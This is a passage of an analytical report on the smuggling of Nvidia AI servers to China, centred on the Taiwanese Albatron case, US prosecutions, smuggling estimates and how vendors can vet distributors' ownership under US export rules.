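The maximum sentence is five years, compared with 20 under the US export control act. The legal theory also works best against insiders. A smuggler who deceived Nvidia and Supermicro without help from their employees would owe the companies no duty, so prosecutors might be able to bring charges only over the false documents. Taiwan plans to bring its export controls into line with the American ones, according to *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV Profit in November 2026.

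Lu faces another charge because Albatron is publicly traded. Its shares trade on the Taipei Exchange, Taiwan's over-the-counter market. TechNews' *檢調擴大偵辦 AI 伺服器走私中港澳案，搜索青雲、是方與美超微台灣分公司* (2026) gives its stock code as 5386. Prosecutors allege that Lu, Lin and an electronics businessman surnamed Ho took about NT$39 million ($1.2 million) from Albatron. Between January and April 2026, they allegedly used four false invoices to bill the company for installing, cabling and configuring the B300 servers, work that nobody did.

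Prosecutors charged all three under Taiwan's Securities and Exchange Act, and Ho and Lu confessed. Some reports, such as Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), count eight defendants because Ho, the ninth, faces no charge over the exports. Invoices for installation would also have supported the story that the servers were staying in Taiwan. An auditor who found those invoices in Albatron's accounts might have taken them as a sign that the sale was real.

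### Replies and court hearings

Nvidia disputes the case against its manager, Chang. It told Bloomberg that it had investigated thoroughly and "found no indication that our employee knew of the alleged diversion effort". People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Nvidia representatives also argued to Taiwanese political officials that Chang should not be under investigation. The officials replied that they had no role in the proceedings. The Keelung prosecutors say that no official intervened, and still call Chang the core figure in releasing the servers.

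Nvidia, one of the two alleged victims, denies that its employee knowingly took part, which complicates the charge of breach of trust. The denial doesn't settle whether the employee knew, and Nvidia has an interest in the answer because US rules can attribute an employee's knowledge to the company.

Supermicro said it was cooperating with the Taiwanese authorities, was not a target of their investigation and had not been accused of wrongdoing, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times. The company also said its cooperation had led to the arrests of two former employees, according to *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China*, an Associated Press report published by PBS. A few days before the indictment, it revealed that it had dismissed several people after an internal investigation into smuggling to China. Taiwan has not accused Nvidia of wrongdoing either.

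Albatron moved to appoint an acting chief after prosecutors detained Lu on 30 June, as Chen reported in Digitimes the next day. The company was responding more to the loss of its general manager than to the allegations.

The Keelung District Court has held two preparatory hearings to establish what the two sides dispute before the trial. At the first, on 16 October, Chang said that the charges rested on a misunderstanding of the job, according to UDN's *走私高階伺服器轉賣大陸案開庭 輝達經理喊冤*. Chang argued that approval followed a set procedure and that many decisions were not made by one person. The prosecutors' account supports that point, since it describes four reviewing offices. But it also suggests that they could reply that the other reviewers based their decisions on information Chang had helped to supply.

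Tsai denied the charges at the second hearing, in mid-November. UDN's *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿* reports Tsai's argument that Chief Telecom was like a landlord and that customers in the industry often move their servers. The comparison does not answer the accusation that Tsai helped to stage a tenancy for the inspectors, though a landlord may well have no duty to keep a tenant's machines in the building.

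### What the distributor's role explains

English-language coverage has tended to emphasise that Albatron is listed. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* and Domino Theory both rely on Digitimes for this point.

Prosecutors claim that buying through Albatron hid Flying Tiger's money from Supermicro. Zaobao, working from their press release, reports that the distributor advanced the purchase money to get around the check on its source. UDN also reports that Lu arranged the purchase through Albatron for this purpose. Neither attributes the evasion to Albatron's being a listed company. Journalists inferred that the listing made Supermicro less suspicious, and Tom's Hardware marks this as a presumption.

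Which account is right affects what a vendor should fix. If Albatron's listed status made Supermicro less careful, the remedy is to be more sceptical of listed distributors. On the prosecutors' version, an unlisted distributor with enough cash would have worked just as well, so the remedy is to ask who is financing the end user, whichever company pays the invoice.

Flying Tiger's funds were worth checking, because they probably offered the plainest evidence of a Chinese buyer before any server left Taiwan. Prosecutors say Chang concealed that Flying Tiger was short of money and that a Chinese company was paying for the goods. At about $500,000 per server, the second lot alone would have cost some $32 million, a large sum for a small trading company to explain.

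Albatron also did more than lend its name. Lu allegedly helped plan the purchase, advanced the funds and found a mainland buyer when the first one failed. UDN's reports differ on the order of events. In one, Albatron's financing was part of the plan from July 2025, while in the other, Lu stepped in after the original buyer's money ran short. In the second version, Flying Tiger might have had to abandon the order without a distributor willing to finance it.

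Even so, a direct sale might have gone through. Flying Tiger was on the whitelist in its own name, and both vendors knew it was the declared end user, so the distributor had not hidden the customer from them. The vendors reviewed Flying Tiger, visited its site and approved the sale. Most of the deception happened during those steps, and prosecutors attribute it mainly to Chang, Lin and Tsai, none of whom worked for Albatron.

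The whitelist may even have done harm, if reviewers treated a listing as proof that someone had already examined Flying Tiger's business. The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, which carries a New York Times investigation, reports that only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on the global trade compliance team. Much of the checking fell to sales and partner managers like Chang and Lin, whose main job was to get orders through.

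It is unclear whether the same insiders would have defeated a funds check. Supermicro's finance department might have caught the Chinese payments if it had done the check without relying on Lin. But if Lin had collected the bank statements, Flying Tiger could have prepared them in advance, as it allegedly did with the other documents. The site visit is a discouraging precedent, because honest staff attended and were still fooled.

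Wang's discovery suggests that Supermicro had another chance to question the order. If UDN's account is right, a salesperson using the company's internal system could see that Albatron had B300 servers available, although the servers in this order were supposed to go to Flying Tiger's data centre. Wang had a friend with a customer for the servers, but a compliance officer looking at the same records might have asked why they were available.

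## How often distributors and resellers appear in diversion cases

If the Taiwanese prosecutors are right, smugglers can use even a listed distributor like Albatron, but one case is poor evidence of how often they do. By December 2026, prosecutors had brought at least eight cases over AI chips or servers bound for China, seven of them in the United States. In three of the eight, the accused allegedly bought from a distributor or reseller. These cases are enough to justify checking the customers behind a distributor, but they do not show how often sales through distributors are diverted, because nobody has published how many lawful sales take the same route.

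### Prosecutions to December 2026

The count starts from a tally by Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote an early estimate of chip smuggling for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He found six US prosecutions up to May 2026. In four, the defendants bought from server makers. In another, the source was a reseller in Alabama, and in the last it was a reseller in Massachusetts along with other suppliers. Since then, US prosecutors have charged Greg Lui, a California businessman, and Taiwan has indicted the nine people in the Albatron case.

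The table lists the cases with the most public detail. Its rows do not match Grunewald's six exactly because writers divide the cases differently. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, counts four federal cases since November 2025, with 11 people charged. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts five cases and 14 defendants.

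| Case | Who sold to the accused | Intermediary or front | Listed distributor | Vendor staff accused | Value | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and Yang, Los Angeles | Probably a server maker | Front company in California | None reported | None reported | Tens of millions of dollars | Charged August 2025; one defendant probably sentenced June 2026 |
| Hsu and Hao Global, Houston | A supplier in North Carolina | Shell company in Texas | None reported | None reported | At least $160 million, including attempts | Guilty pleas, October 2025 |
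| Gong and Yuan, Houston | Unnamed suppliers | Straw purchasers and other intermediaries | None reported | None reported | Not stated separately | Not guilty pleas; awaiting trial in March 2026 |
| Ho, Raymond, Li and Chen, Florida and Alabama | Alabama reseller | Reseller, then a front company in Tampa | None reported | None reported; reseller's founder charged | $3.89 million received from China | Charged November 2025 |
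| Supermicro co-founder and two others | Supermicro | Company in Southeast Asia | None reported | Yes | $2.5 billion sold; at least $510 million allegedly sent to China | One guilty plea, one not guilty plea, one defendant at large |
| Lui and Earthmade, Los Angeles | US manufacturers | Lui's own company | None reported | None reported | More than $300 million | Charged September 2026 |
| Flying Tiger, Taiwan | Supermicro, through Albatron | Distributor, then a local trader | Yes | Yes | 130 servers, of which 74 allegedly reached China | Indicted August 2026; preparatory hearings held |

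The US Department of Justice accused Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang of knowingly exporting the chips in the first row. Their company seems to be the California front company in Grunewald's tally. If so, the chips came from a server maker. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that a federal court in California sentenced an unnamed defendant to a year and a day for conspiring to export AI chips, probably in the same case.

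The Alabama case is the clearest American example of a reseller supplying smugglers. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), the buyer was Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never took part in a property deal. Brian Raymond allegedly supplied it with Nvidia chips through an Alabama electronics company. Tom's Hardware identifies this company as Bitworks, which sold several brands of AI hardware and had acquired the chips legally. *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia, 2025) reports that Raymond received $2 million from Janford. Prosecutors say 400 A100 chips reached China through Malaysia and Thailand, and that agents stopped two later exports, with 50 H200 chips in one and ten supercomputers in the other.

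A property company buying hundreds of AI chips is an obvious red flag. But if Raymond knew where the chips were going, as prosecutors allege, no check by Bitworks would have helped. The only sellers who could have stopped the sale were Bitworks's suppliers, and they would have had to ask who its customers were.

The two Houston rows come from Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation led from Texas. In the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, prosecutors say that Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for them. Dennis reports that Hsu bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina, but does not specify whether the supplier was a server maker or a reseller.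 Hsu has agreed to cooperate with the authorities, according to Covering Katy News, a local outlet.

Prosecutors say Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan separately conspired with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company. Gong's associates allegedly obtained chips through straw purchasers and other intermediaries, who claimed the goods were for American customers or for countries that needed no licence. The Wire China reports that both men pleaded not guilty and face a jury trial.

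A sale from one US company to another is not an export, so the seller needs no export licence and may see no reason to involve its export staff. A reseller in Ohio can therefore be as useful to a smuggler as one in Singapore. The licence rule of November 2026 does not affect such a sale unless the seller knows the chips will leave the country.

Lui owned Earthmade Computer, a private company near Los Angeles. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), prosecutors allege that manufacturers received false documents naming users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and that freight companies then sent the servers on to China. Earthmade received more than $176 million in 2024 from two Malaysian shipping companies. The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* describes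 one purchase of 27 servers with H100 chips from an unnamed US manufacturer for about $7.6 million. The packing list gave Kuala Lumpur as the destination, but an alleged accomplice soon emailed a Malaysian official to say that all 27 had gone to China.

### Which firms count as intermediaries

Under Grunewald's method, the Lui case counts as a purchase from a server maker. But Earthmade bought the servers from the manufacturer and said it was selling them to customers in Southeast Asia, which makes it a reseller in the ordinary sense. The manufacturer relied on an intermediary's word about who would use the servers, much as it would with a distributor.

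The count therefore depends on which middlemen are counted. Smugglers bought from a distributor or reseller in two of Grunewald's six cases, or three of eight with the Lui and Taiwan cases added. Including Earthmade, where the vendor sold to a reseller that turned out to be the smuggler, makes it four of eight. The broadest count includes any company between the vendor and the Chinese user, even a front company posing as the end user. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that all the known diversion cases went through middlemen of this kind.

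In four of the eight cases, someone in the trade bought the goods to resell them, and the natural safeguard would have been a look-through check on that buyer's customers. The other four mostly called for a better check on the immediate buyer. The number of resale cases is probably the most useful figure for a vendor deciding where to spend its compliance budget.

Comparing the cases by dollar value gives a different picture. Dennis adds up the values in four federal cases and gets about $974 million, of which the Supermicro case makes up 52%, Lui's 31%, Houston 16% and the Alabama case 0.4%. Dennis notes that these figures measure different things, because the Alabama sum is what the accused received and the others are mostly the value of the goods. Even so, the Alabama case, the clearest example of a reseller as the source, was tiny. About half the money was in the Supermicro case, where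 prosecutors allege that company insiders sold servers directly to a company in Southeast Asia that passed them on.

There is even less evidence about publicly listed distributors. Albatron is the only one in the table, and EconoTimes and the other accounts of the American cases mention none. Supermicro is listed, but it was the vendor. One case in eight is not enough to show whether a listing makes a distributor safer, even if the Taiwanese court convicts every defendant.

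### The action against Arrow Electronics

The US government has acted once against companies it linked to a very large publicly traded distributor, although not over AI chips. The distributor, Colorado-based Arrow Electronics, had global sales of $28 billion in 2024, according to Karen Freifeld of Reuters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), which took effect on 8 October 2025, added Arrow China Electronics Trading, Arrow Electronics (Hong Kong) and eight other companies. The agency said that Gulf and Middle Eastern countries had found American electronic components in the debris of armed drones operated by Iranian proxies, including the Houthis, and that the ten companies had "facilitated the purchase of some of these electronic components".

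The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would presume denial of licences to supply either company with anything covered by US export rules. Arrow said that its units complied fully with US regulations. Bloomberg's *Chip Firm Arrow Says Its Units To Be Removed from US Blacklist* (2025) reported the reversal less than two weeks later. On 10 November, BIS's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) formally removed Arrow China and six names that BIS had treated as aliases of the Hong Kong company.

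BIS said it removed them because of new information about how the companies were related and their commitments to improve export compliance. It did not say whether its original account of the drone parts was wrong. The Hong Kong company stayed on the list. Freifeld reports that Arrow's spokesman, John Hourigan, called it a subsidiary when BIS listed it but later said it was not affiliated with Arrow.

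The episode does not belong in a count of AI chip diversion. It is also a poor comparison because BIS reversed most of it within five weeks, and a distributor of cheap components has far more customers to watch than a seller of AI servers. But it shows that BIS can put even a large distributor's affiliates on the Entity List, and that a vendor supplying a listed affiliate may have to stop shipments within days. The confusion over the Hong Kong company is also a small warning to vendors, who routinely rely on distributors for information about other firms. Even the distributor was briefly unsure which companies belonged to it, and vendors expect distributors to know much more than that about their customers.

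### Epoch AI's estimate of the total

Court cases cover only smuggling that was detected and prosecuted. Epoch AI, an AI research group, tried to estimate the total amount of smuggling in two ways, one based on chips leaving lawful supply chains and the other on chips on sale in China. Every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two estimates should be similar.

For the diversion estimate, Epoch listed the allegations in indictments and news investigations covering 2024 and 2025. These total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly nine-tenths of that computing power comes from two entries, the Supermicro case (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and chips that journalists report as missing from the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed (about 111,000). Epoch counted 126 chips from the Alabama case and, for Hao Global, only the 1,776 that the plea agreement treats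 as having reached China.

Epoch then lowered the total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, and it allowed for specific doubts about the largest cases. For instance, it assumed that Supermicro's buyer had diverted between half and all of the $2.5 billion in servers. Next, it raised the total to account for undetected smuggling. Its middle estimate was that about 25% of diversion is detected, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch considered these closer comparisons than drug smuggling because catching one repeat offender can reveal years of earlier deals.

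The detection rate has a very large effect on the estimate. In a rough calculation, if three-quarters of the alleged Supermicro total, half of the Megaspeed total (a share assumed for this example) and all the chips in the smaller cases reached China, that would be about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Reducing this by a fifth for inaccurate reporting leaves 153,000.

| Share of diversion detected | Implied total smuggled (H100-equivalents) |
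|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch ran a Monte Carlo simulation instead of using single values like these. The simulation repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and calculates the total, which produces a range of results. Its diversion estimate has a median of about 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying only the detection rate in the rough calculation gives a range close to Epoch's. Epoch gives the 90% range for this rate as 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a footnote.

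Epoch's resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one handles, following the method that Grunewald and Tim Fist used for CNAS. For 2024, Epoch assumed 38 to 150 sellers, based on reporters' attempts to count them, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Central values of roughly 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each give a total of 120,000 chips, but a few very large sellers can raise the total well above that.

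For 2025, Epoch widened its range for the number of sellers to between 20 and 200. It also allowed for bigger operations between April and July, when Washington had stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. The *Financial Times* had reported that a single seller, Gate of the Era, moved almost $400 million of chips in that period. Epoch then scaled up its estimate to account for chips that never pass through such sellers. The result was a median of about 700,000, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

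Combining the two methods, with more weight on the diversion side, gave a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power, and the upper end would be most of it.

The overlap between the methods is mildly reassuring, but they are not fully independent, because some of the same chips probably appear in both. Other public estimates also share material. CNAS put the 2024 total at 140,000 chips, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk used that figure to estimate a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch's resale model also borrows from CNAS, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement among independent estimates would be.

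None of this shows what share went through distributors. Epoch's assumption that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through grey-market intermediaries doesn't measure that share, because those intermediaries sell chips inside China after the smuggling. Supermicro could sell a chip directly to a front company, for example, and the chip could still reach its user through a broker in Shenzhen. Epoch used the 82% figure only to scale up its resale estimate.

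Regulators may learn more from how concentrated the known diversion is. Nearly nine-tenths of the hardware on Epoch's list went through two large buyers that looked like cloud companies or data centre operators. A policy focused on distributors would have missed most of it. But small resale deals are the least likely to reach a court or a newspaper, so the list probably exaggerates the concentration.

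### What C4ADS found in public records

Chinese procurement notices and customs records can show deals that have not been prosecuted. C4ADS, a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used both. C4ADS (2026) reports that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, worth $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. In trade data from 2023 to 2025, it also identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. The average shipment was worth about $268,000, less than the price of one new AI server.

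Resellers appear throughout the procurement records. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, a fact sheet on the same research, reports that regional Chinese resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products often handled the purchases. The chips tended to be a small part of large orders for many products. In one contract, an institute under China's industry ministry bought four A100 chips from Unigroup Guoxin, a subsidiary of the state-linked technology group Tsinghua Unigroup. As of June 2026, Unigroup Guoxin was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.

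Two other projects found similar patterns. In earlier work with the *New York Times*, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents. It also used trade records to identify a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing servers with restricted chips from Taiwan and had sent out similar hardware. Costello (2026), writing for WireScreen, examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced 374 companies, including shell companies and commercial intermediaries. WireScreen sells this kind of data, so it has an interest in the result, but the number of intermediaries is consistent with C4ADS's findings.

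These resellers are at the Chinese end of the supply chain. A contract between a university in Shanghai and a local reseller identifies the last seller, who may have bought the chips from a broker who bought them from somebody else. It usually contains no information about how the chips left Nvidia's authorised partners, or whether a distributor in Taiwan or Singapore handled them. There could therefore be many Chinese resellers whether foreign distributors handled most of the diverted chips or very few.

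Some of the chips may not have been smuggled recently, or at all. Controls on the A100 began in October 2022, and a reseller could be selling stock that entered China before then. One of the fact sheet's examples, a university's tender for two A800 chips and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards, had not yet led to a contract. The customs records are better evidence of movement across borders, but they rely on exporters' descriptions of the goods, which smugglers have good reason to falsify.

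C4ADS concludes that its figures "almost certainly understate" the volume of diverted chips, since they cover a short period of procurement and only chips that the documents mention by name. The gap is probably very large, because its 56 chips are less than 0.01% of Epoch's median estimate of total smuggling, although the two cover different periods. Private companies, which presumably buy most of China's AI hardware, also don't have to publish their contracts. The records are more useful for showing that certain kinds of buyer and seller exist than for measuring either group.

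### Why there is no rate yet

There are no figures for the share of diversion that goes through distributors or for the share of ordinary sales that does. Both are needed to judge how risky distributors are.

US prosecutors favour cases with a link to the United States, because they can arrest the suspects and obtain the bank records. Hsu, Lui and the Janford defendants all worked from the United States, and Lui's and Hsu's goods left from there. But server makers ship much of their AI hardware from factories in Asia. If a Singapore distributor sells such servers to a Malaysian reseller, who sends them to Shenzhen, there may be no American suspect to arrest. Other governments may also have no suitable law, as in Taiwan. This bias probably makes foreign distributors look rarer in diversion than they are.

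Other biases have the opposite effect. An established distributor keeps better records, so a case against it is easier to prove than one against a shell company that has already closed. Chance also affects which cases come to light, as Taiwan's began partly with an unrelated drug investigation. Prosecutions also lag behind the sales, so the listed cases involve older controls and compliance habits. Lui, for example, was charged in September 2026 over offences allegedly committed in 2023 and 2024.

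The other missing figure is the channel's share of sales, because vendors have not published how many restricted servers pass through distributors and resellers. If 10% of sales went through the channel and two of six diversion cases involved it, the channel would be over-represented about threefold. The table shows how this ratio changes with other shares and with the broader count of four cases in eight.

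| Assumed share of sales through the channel | Over-representation, 2 of 6 cases | Over-representation, 4 of 8 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 times | 5 times |
| 20% | 1.7 times | 2.5 times |
| One-third | 1 (none) | 1.5 times |
| Half | 0.7 times | 1 (none) |

The same six cases could therefore make distributors and resellers look dangerous or slightly safer than direct sales, depending on their share of sales. The ratio also understates the difference between the two routes because it compares the channel with a total that includes it. At a 10% share, an average channel sale would be about 4.5 times as likely as a direct one to end up in a prosecution.

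Six cases are also too few to rule out chance. If 10% of sales went through the channel and were no riskier than other sales, two or more of six cases would involve it about 11% of the time. The standard 95% confidence interval for two in six runs from about 4% to 78%. The real uncertainty is greater, because the interval assumes a random sample of all diversion and these six cases are not one.

It is also unclear which sales belong in the denominator. The largest cloud companies buy huge numbers of chips, and few people suspect them of reselling servers to China. Suppose they buy half of all AI hardware and never use a distributor. If the channel has 10% of total sales, it then has 20% of the sales that a smuggler could plausibly imitate, and the threefold over-representation falls to 1.7 times. A vendor could do this calculation for its own orders. It could count failed checks and refused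 orders as well as prosecutions, which would give it far more than six cases.

BIS may soon be able to work out how much of the trade in the five countries covered by the November 2026 rule passes through intermediaries. The rule requires licence applications and monthly reports that name the parties, and the agency could compare the intermediaries' share of trade with their share of the cases it investigates there. These filings would not provide similar information about Taiwan, where Albatron bought its servers, or about sales inside the United States.

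## Vetting and auditing the distributor itself

A vendor cannot look up a diversion rate for distributors, so it has to judge each one on the facts it can collect about it. It should do this before the first sale and periodically afterwards, starting with ownership, because a distributor's ownership can mean that every sale to it needs a licence.

### Who owns and controls the distributor

The vendor starts by drawing an ownership chart. It asks for the registration documents of the distributor and every company above it, up to the people or government that ultimately own it. It then gets the same documents from public registers, since a distributor can forge its own copies. For each company, it records the shareholders and their percentages, the directors, the address and any earlier names, and checks the names and addresses against the Entity List.

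Searching the BIS Entity List for the distributor's name is quick but a weak check, because BIS lists companies by name and address. BIS added Inspur, a Chinese server maker majority-owned by Shandong province, in March 2023. The Indian Express' *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America's best AI chips*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that Inspur registered its main business at a building down the road days later. American suppliers could also keep selling to subsidiaries that BIS had not named. Space Daily's *US imposes trade restrictions on dozens of entities with eye on China* reports that BIS named some of them two years later.

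In September 2025 BIS tried to close this gap with its affiliates rule, which extends the restrictions on a listed company to any foreign company in which listed companies own 50% or more. BIS wrote in the Federal Register (2025) that it designed the threshold to match long-standing practice at the US Treasury, which administers financial sanctions.

The Affiliates Rule is not in force. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 and has now extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). The law firm Dechert explains in *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) that the requirements will return after that date unless BIS acts again. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) links the suspension to a trade truce in which Beijing suspended its own limits on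 rare earth exports. The rule's return therefore probably depends more on trade talks than on anything distributors do.

Under the rule, a listed company's direct and indirect stakes both count, and the stakes of several listed companies add up. The Treasury's method applies the 50% test at each level of the ownership chart. A holding company that meets the test counts as restricted itself, so its whole stake in the next company down counts. The table applies this to a distributor in Taiwan that wants to buy AI servers.

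| Owners of the Taiwanese distributor | Covered if the affiliates rule returns | Licence needed now because of ownership |
|---|---|---|
| A listed Chinese company owns 60% | Yes | Yes, because the parent is in China |
| Two listed Chinese companies own 30% and 25% | Yes, at 55% together | Perhaps, if BIS treats one of them as the ultimate parent |
| A listed Singapore company owns 50% of a holding company, which owns 50% of the distributor | Yes | No |
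| A listed Singapore company owns 49% of a holding company, which owns all of the distributor | No | No |

The distributor in the third row is covered even though the listed company's economic share is only 25%, while the one in the fourth row is not covered at 49%. A vendor that checks only for the legal threshold would approve a distributor whose owner had arranged the shares to stay just below it.

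For AI servers, the affiliates rule would add least where the owner is Chinese, because the older licence requirement for companies with a Chinese parent already covers most of those sales. It would matter more for owners elsewhere. Crowell & Moring advises that Red Flag 29, a duty attached to the rule, still applies. It requires an exporter that knows of a listed shareholder to find out how much that shareholder owns. This advice is doubtful, because BIS includes part 732 of its regulations, which contains the red flags, among the parts whose amendments it has suspended. Either way, a vendor that finds a listed shareholder has good reason to ask about the size of the stake.

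A lender with a claim on everything a distributor owns can also have a great deal of influence over it without holding shares. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US authorities suspect of diverting chips to China, borrowed money in 2024 from Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged its entire business as collateral, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), a Reuters report. Speedmatrix had assets of about $2.1 billion at the end of that year. Alibaba calls the US blacklisting of Apex erroneous and says Apex never diverted restricted chips. Many countries keep a public register of lenders' claims on company assets, which the vendor should read along with the register of shareholders.

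Checking a distributor's shareholders and lenders does not always reveal its links to other companies. The Indian Express describes Maginfra, a government-owned Chinese company founded in 2025 that imported more than $700 million of servers from Malaysia in six months. Maginfra has no direct link to Inspur on paper, but its registered address is down the street from Inspur's headquarters, and people who had worked for Inspur filed many of its patents. The Commerce Department still approved a licence for Maginfra to buy H200 chips, so officials either missed these links or did not think them disqualifying.

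### What a partner badge and a stock listing prove

Nvidia gives many of its business customers a partner status, with grades such as "preferred" and "elite". Other sellers may take this status as a sign that Nvidia has already vetted the company. The companies in the best-documented cases are cloud operators and server sellers rather than distributors in the strict sense, but all of them supply Nvidia hardware or computing time to others.

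RiCloud AI, a data centre company in San Jose, California, became an Nvidia partner by December 2025, ten weeks after it was incorporated. It is now a preferred partner, which gives it priority access to chips. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* traced its ownership, with help from C4ADS, to Yuxing InfoTech, which is headquartered in Shenzhen and listed in Hong Kong. The US government has accused neither company of wrongdoing, and a Chinese parent does not make a sale inside the United States illegal. Nvidia did not answer CBS News' questions about the background checks it had done.

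Other companies were already relying on the badge. On 2 December 2025, GIBO, a Nasdaq-listed animation company, announced a partnership with RiCloud, and its chief executive cited RiCloud's Nvidia status as a reason for confidence (GIBO, 2025). According to the announcement, RiCloud had three gigawatts of computing capacity worldwide, enough to power roughly 200,000 servers like those in the Taiwan case. The figure may have included a wider group of companies or future plans, but it is still a remarkable claim for a company about ten weeks old. A seller could test it by asking for the addresses of the sites.

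RiCloud's customers would also have raised questions. In 2026 it agreed to lease 300 B300 servers for $120 million to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese whisky importer that is also listed on Nasdaq. The contract is worth about 200 times Agencia's profit from the year before, which was $609,000. CBS News reports that Agencia made its data centre commitments after Yuxing's chairman also became Agencia's chairman. The press release on Agencia's move into data centres described it as part of a strategic review. Sharing a chairman is legal, but it means that RiCloud's parent may have had a say on both sides of the contract.

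The listing helped in this case because a listed parent has to publish its headquarters, directors and large deals, so an outsider could draw the ownership chart without RiCloud's help. The listing did not show whether anyone at Nvidia had drawn one. In November 2025, Nvidia began reporting sales by customers' headquarters instead of their billing addresses, which moved $7.9 billion of its 2024 sales to China. Its finance staff therefore already have part of the information that a compliance check needs. Nvidia cautions that a customer's headquarters, the end user and the shipping destination can all differ, according to IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners*.

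Aivres, a California server maker with Nvidia's elite status, was called Inspur Systems until the US added its Chinese parent group to the Entity List. Aivres is not on the list. Using trade records, the New York Times found that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including more than $3 billion of computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Megaspeed was among the recipients. The records do not establish that any of this hardware went to China illegally. Four officials told the Times that federal authorities had begun looking into Aivres's business. Inspur and Aivres did not respond to the newspaper, and Nvidia said it did not support diverted products.

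Reports of who owns Aivres differ. Asia Times, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Inspur owns 33% of Aivres, below the 50% threshold in the affiliates rule. PC Gamer, describing a Journal investigation, reports that Inspur's one-third stake is in Aivres's parent. Court filings describe Aivres as an indirect subsidiary of IEIT Systems, a company in the Inspur group. These accounts would be consistent if IEIT controls Aivres and Inspur owns a third of IEIT. Whether Aivres meets the threshold would then depend on which of those companies BIS has listed. The rule covers foreign companies, so it may not apply to Aivres, a California company, whatever the percentage. Tom's Hardware reports that Aivres does not publish its ownership structure, but a vendor can require Aivres to disclose it as a condition of supply.

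Megaspeed won Nvidia's approval within four days and became its largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The Financial Times, cited by Reuters, reported that Megaspeed used its relationship with Alibaba to get that approval. If so, Nvidia relied on another company's reputation to judge Megaspeed, much as a vendor does when it trusts a customer because of the distributor. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed itself had diverted the restricted servers that turned up at a Shanghai data centre.

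An official listing can also come late. US authorities opened their investigation in 2024. Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list the next month, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List 17 months later, on 23 November 2026. Until then, a server maker or distributor that checked only the official list would not have found Megaspeed on it. Aivres's reported exports include shipments from before and after June 2025, but the published totals do not separate Megaspeed's deliveries by date, so it is unclear whether any of them came after Nvidia had stopped selling to the company.

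Sharetronic Data Technology is a publicly listed Chinese company that has been in business for more than 20 years. Bloomberg examined invoices recording that it sold 276 Supermicro and 32 Dell servers to a Shenzhen subsidiary for $92 million in May and June 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* reports that the invoices list server models, not chips, but that every chip offered in those models was under US export controls at the time. Sharetronic says its servers came from "legal and compliant channels" and that it has no business relationship with Supermicro. Dell says it has no record of the alleged sales.

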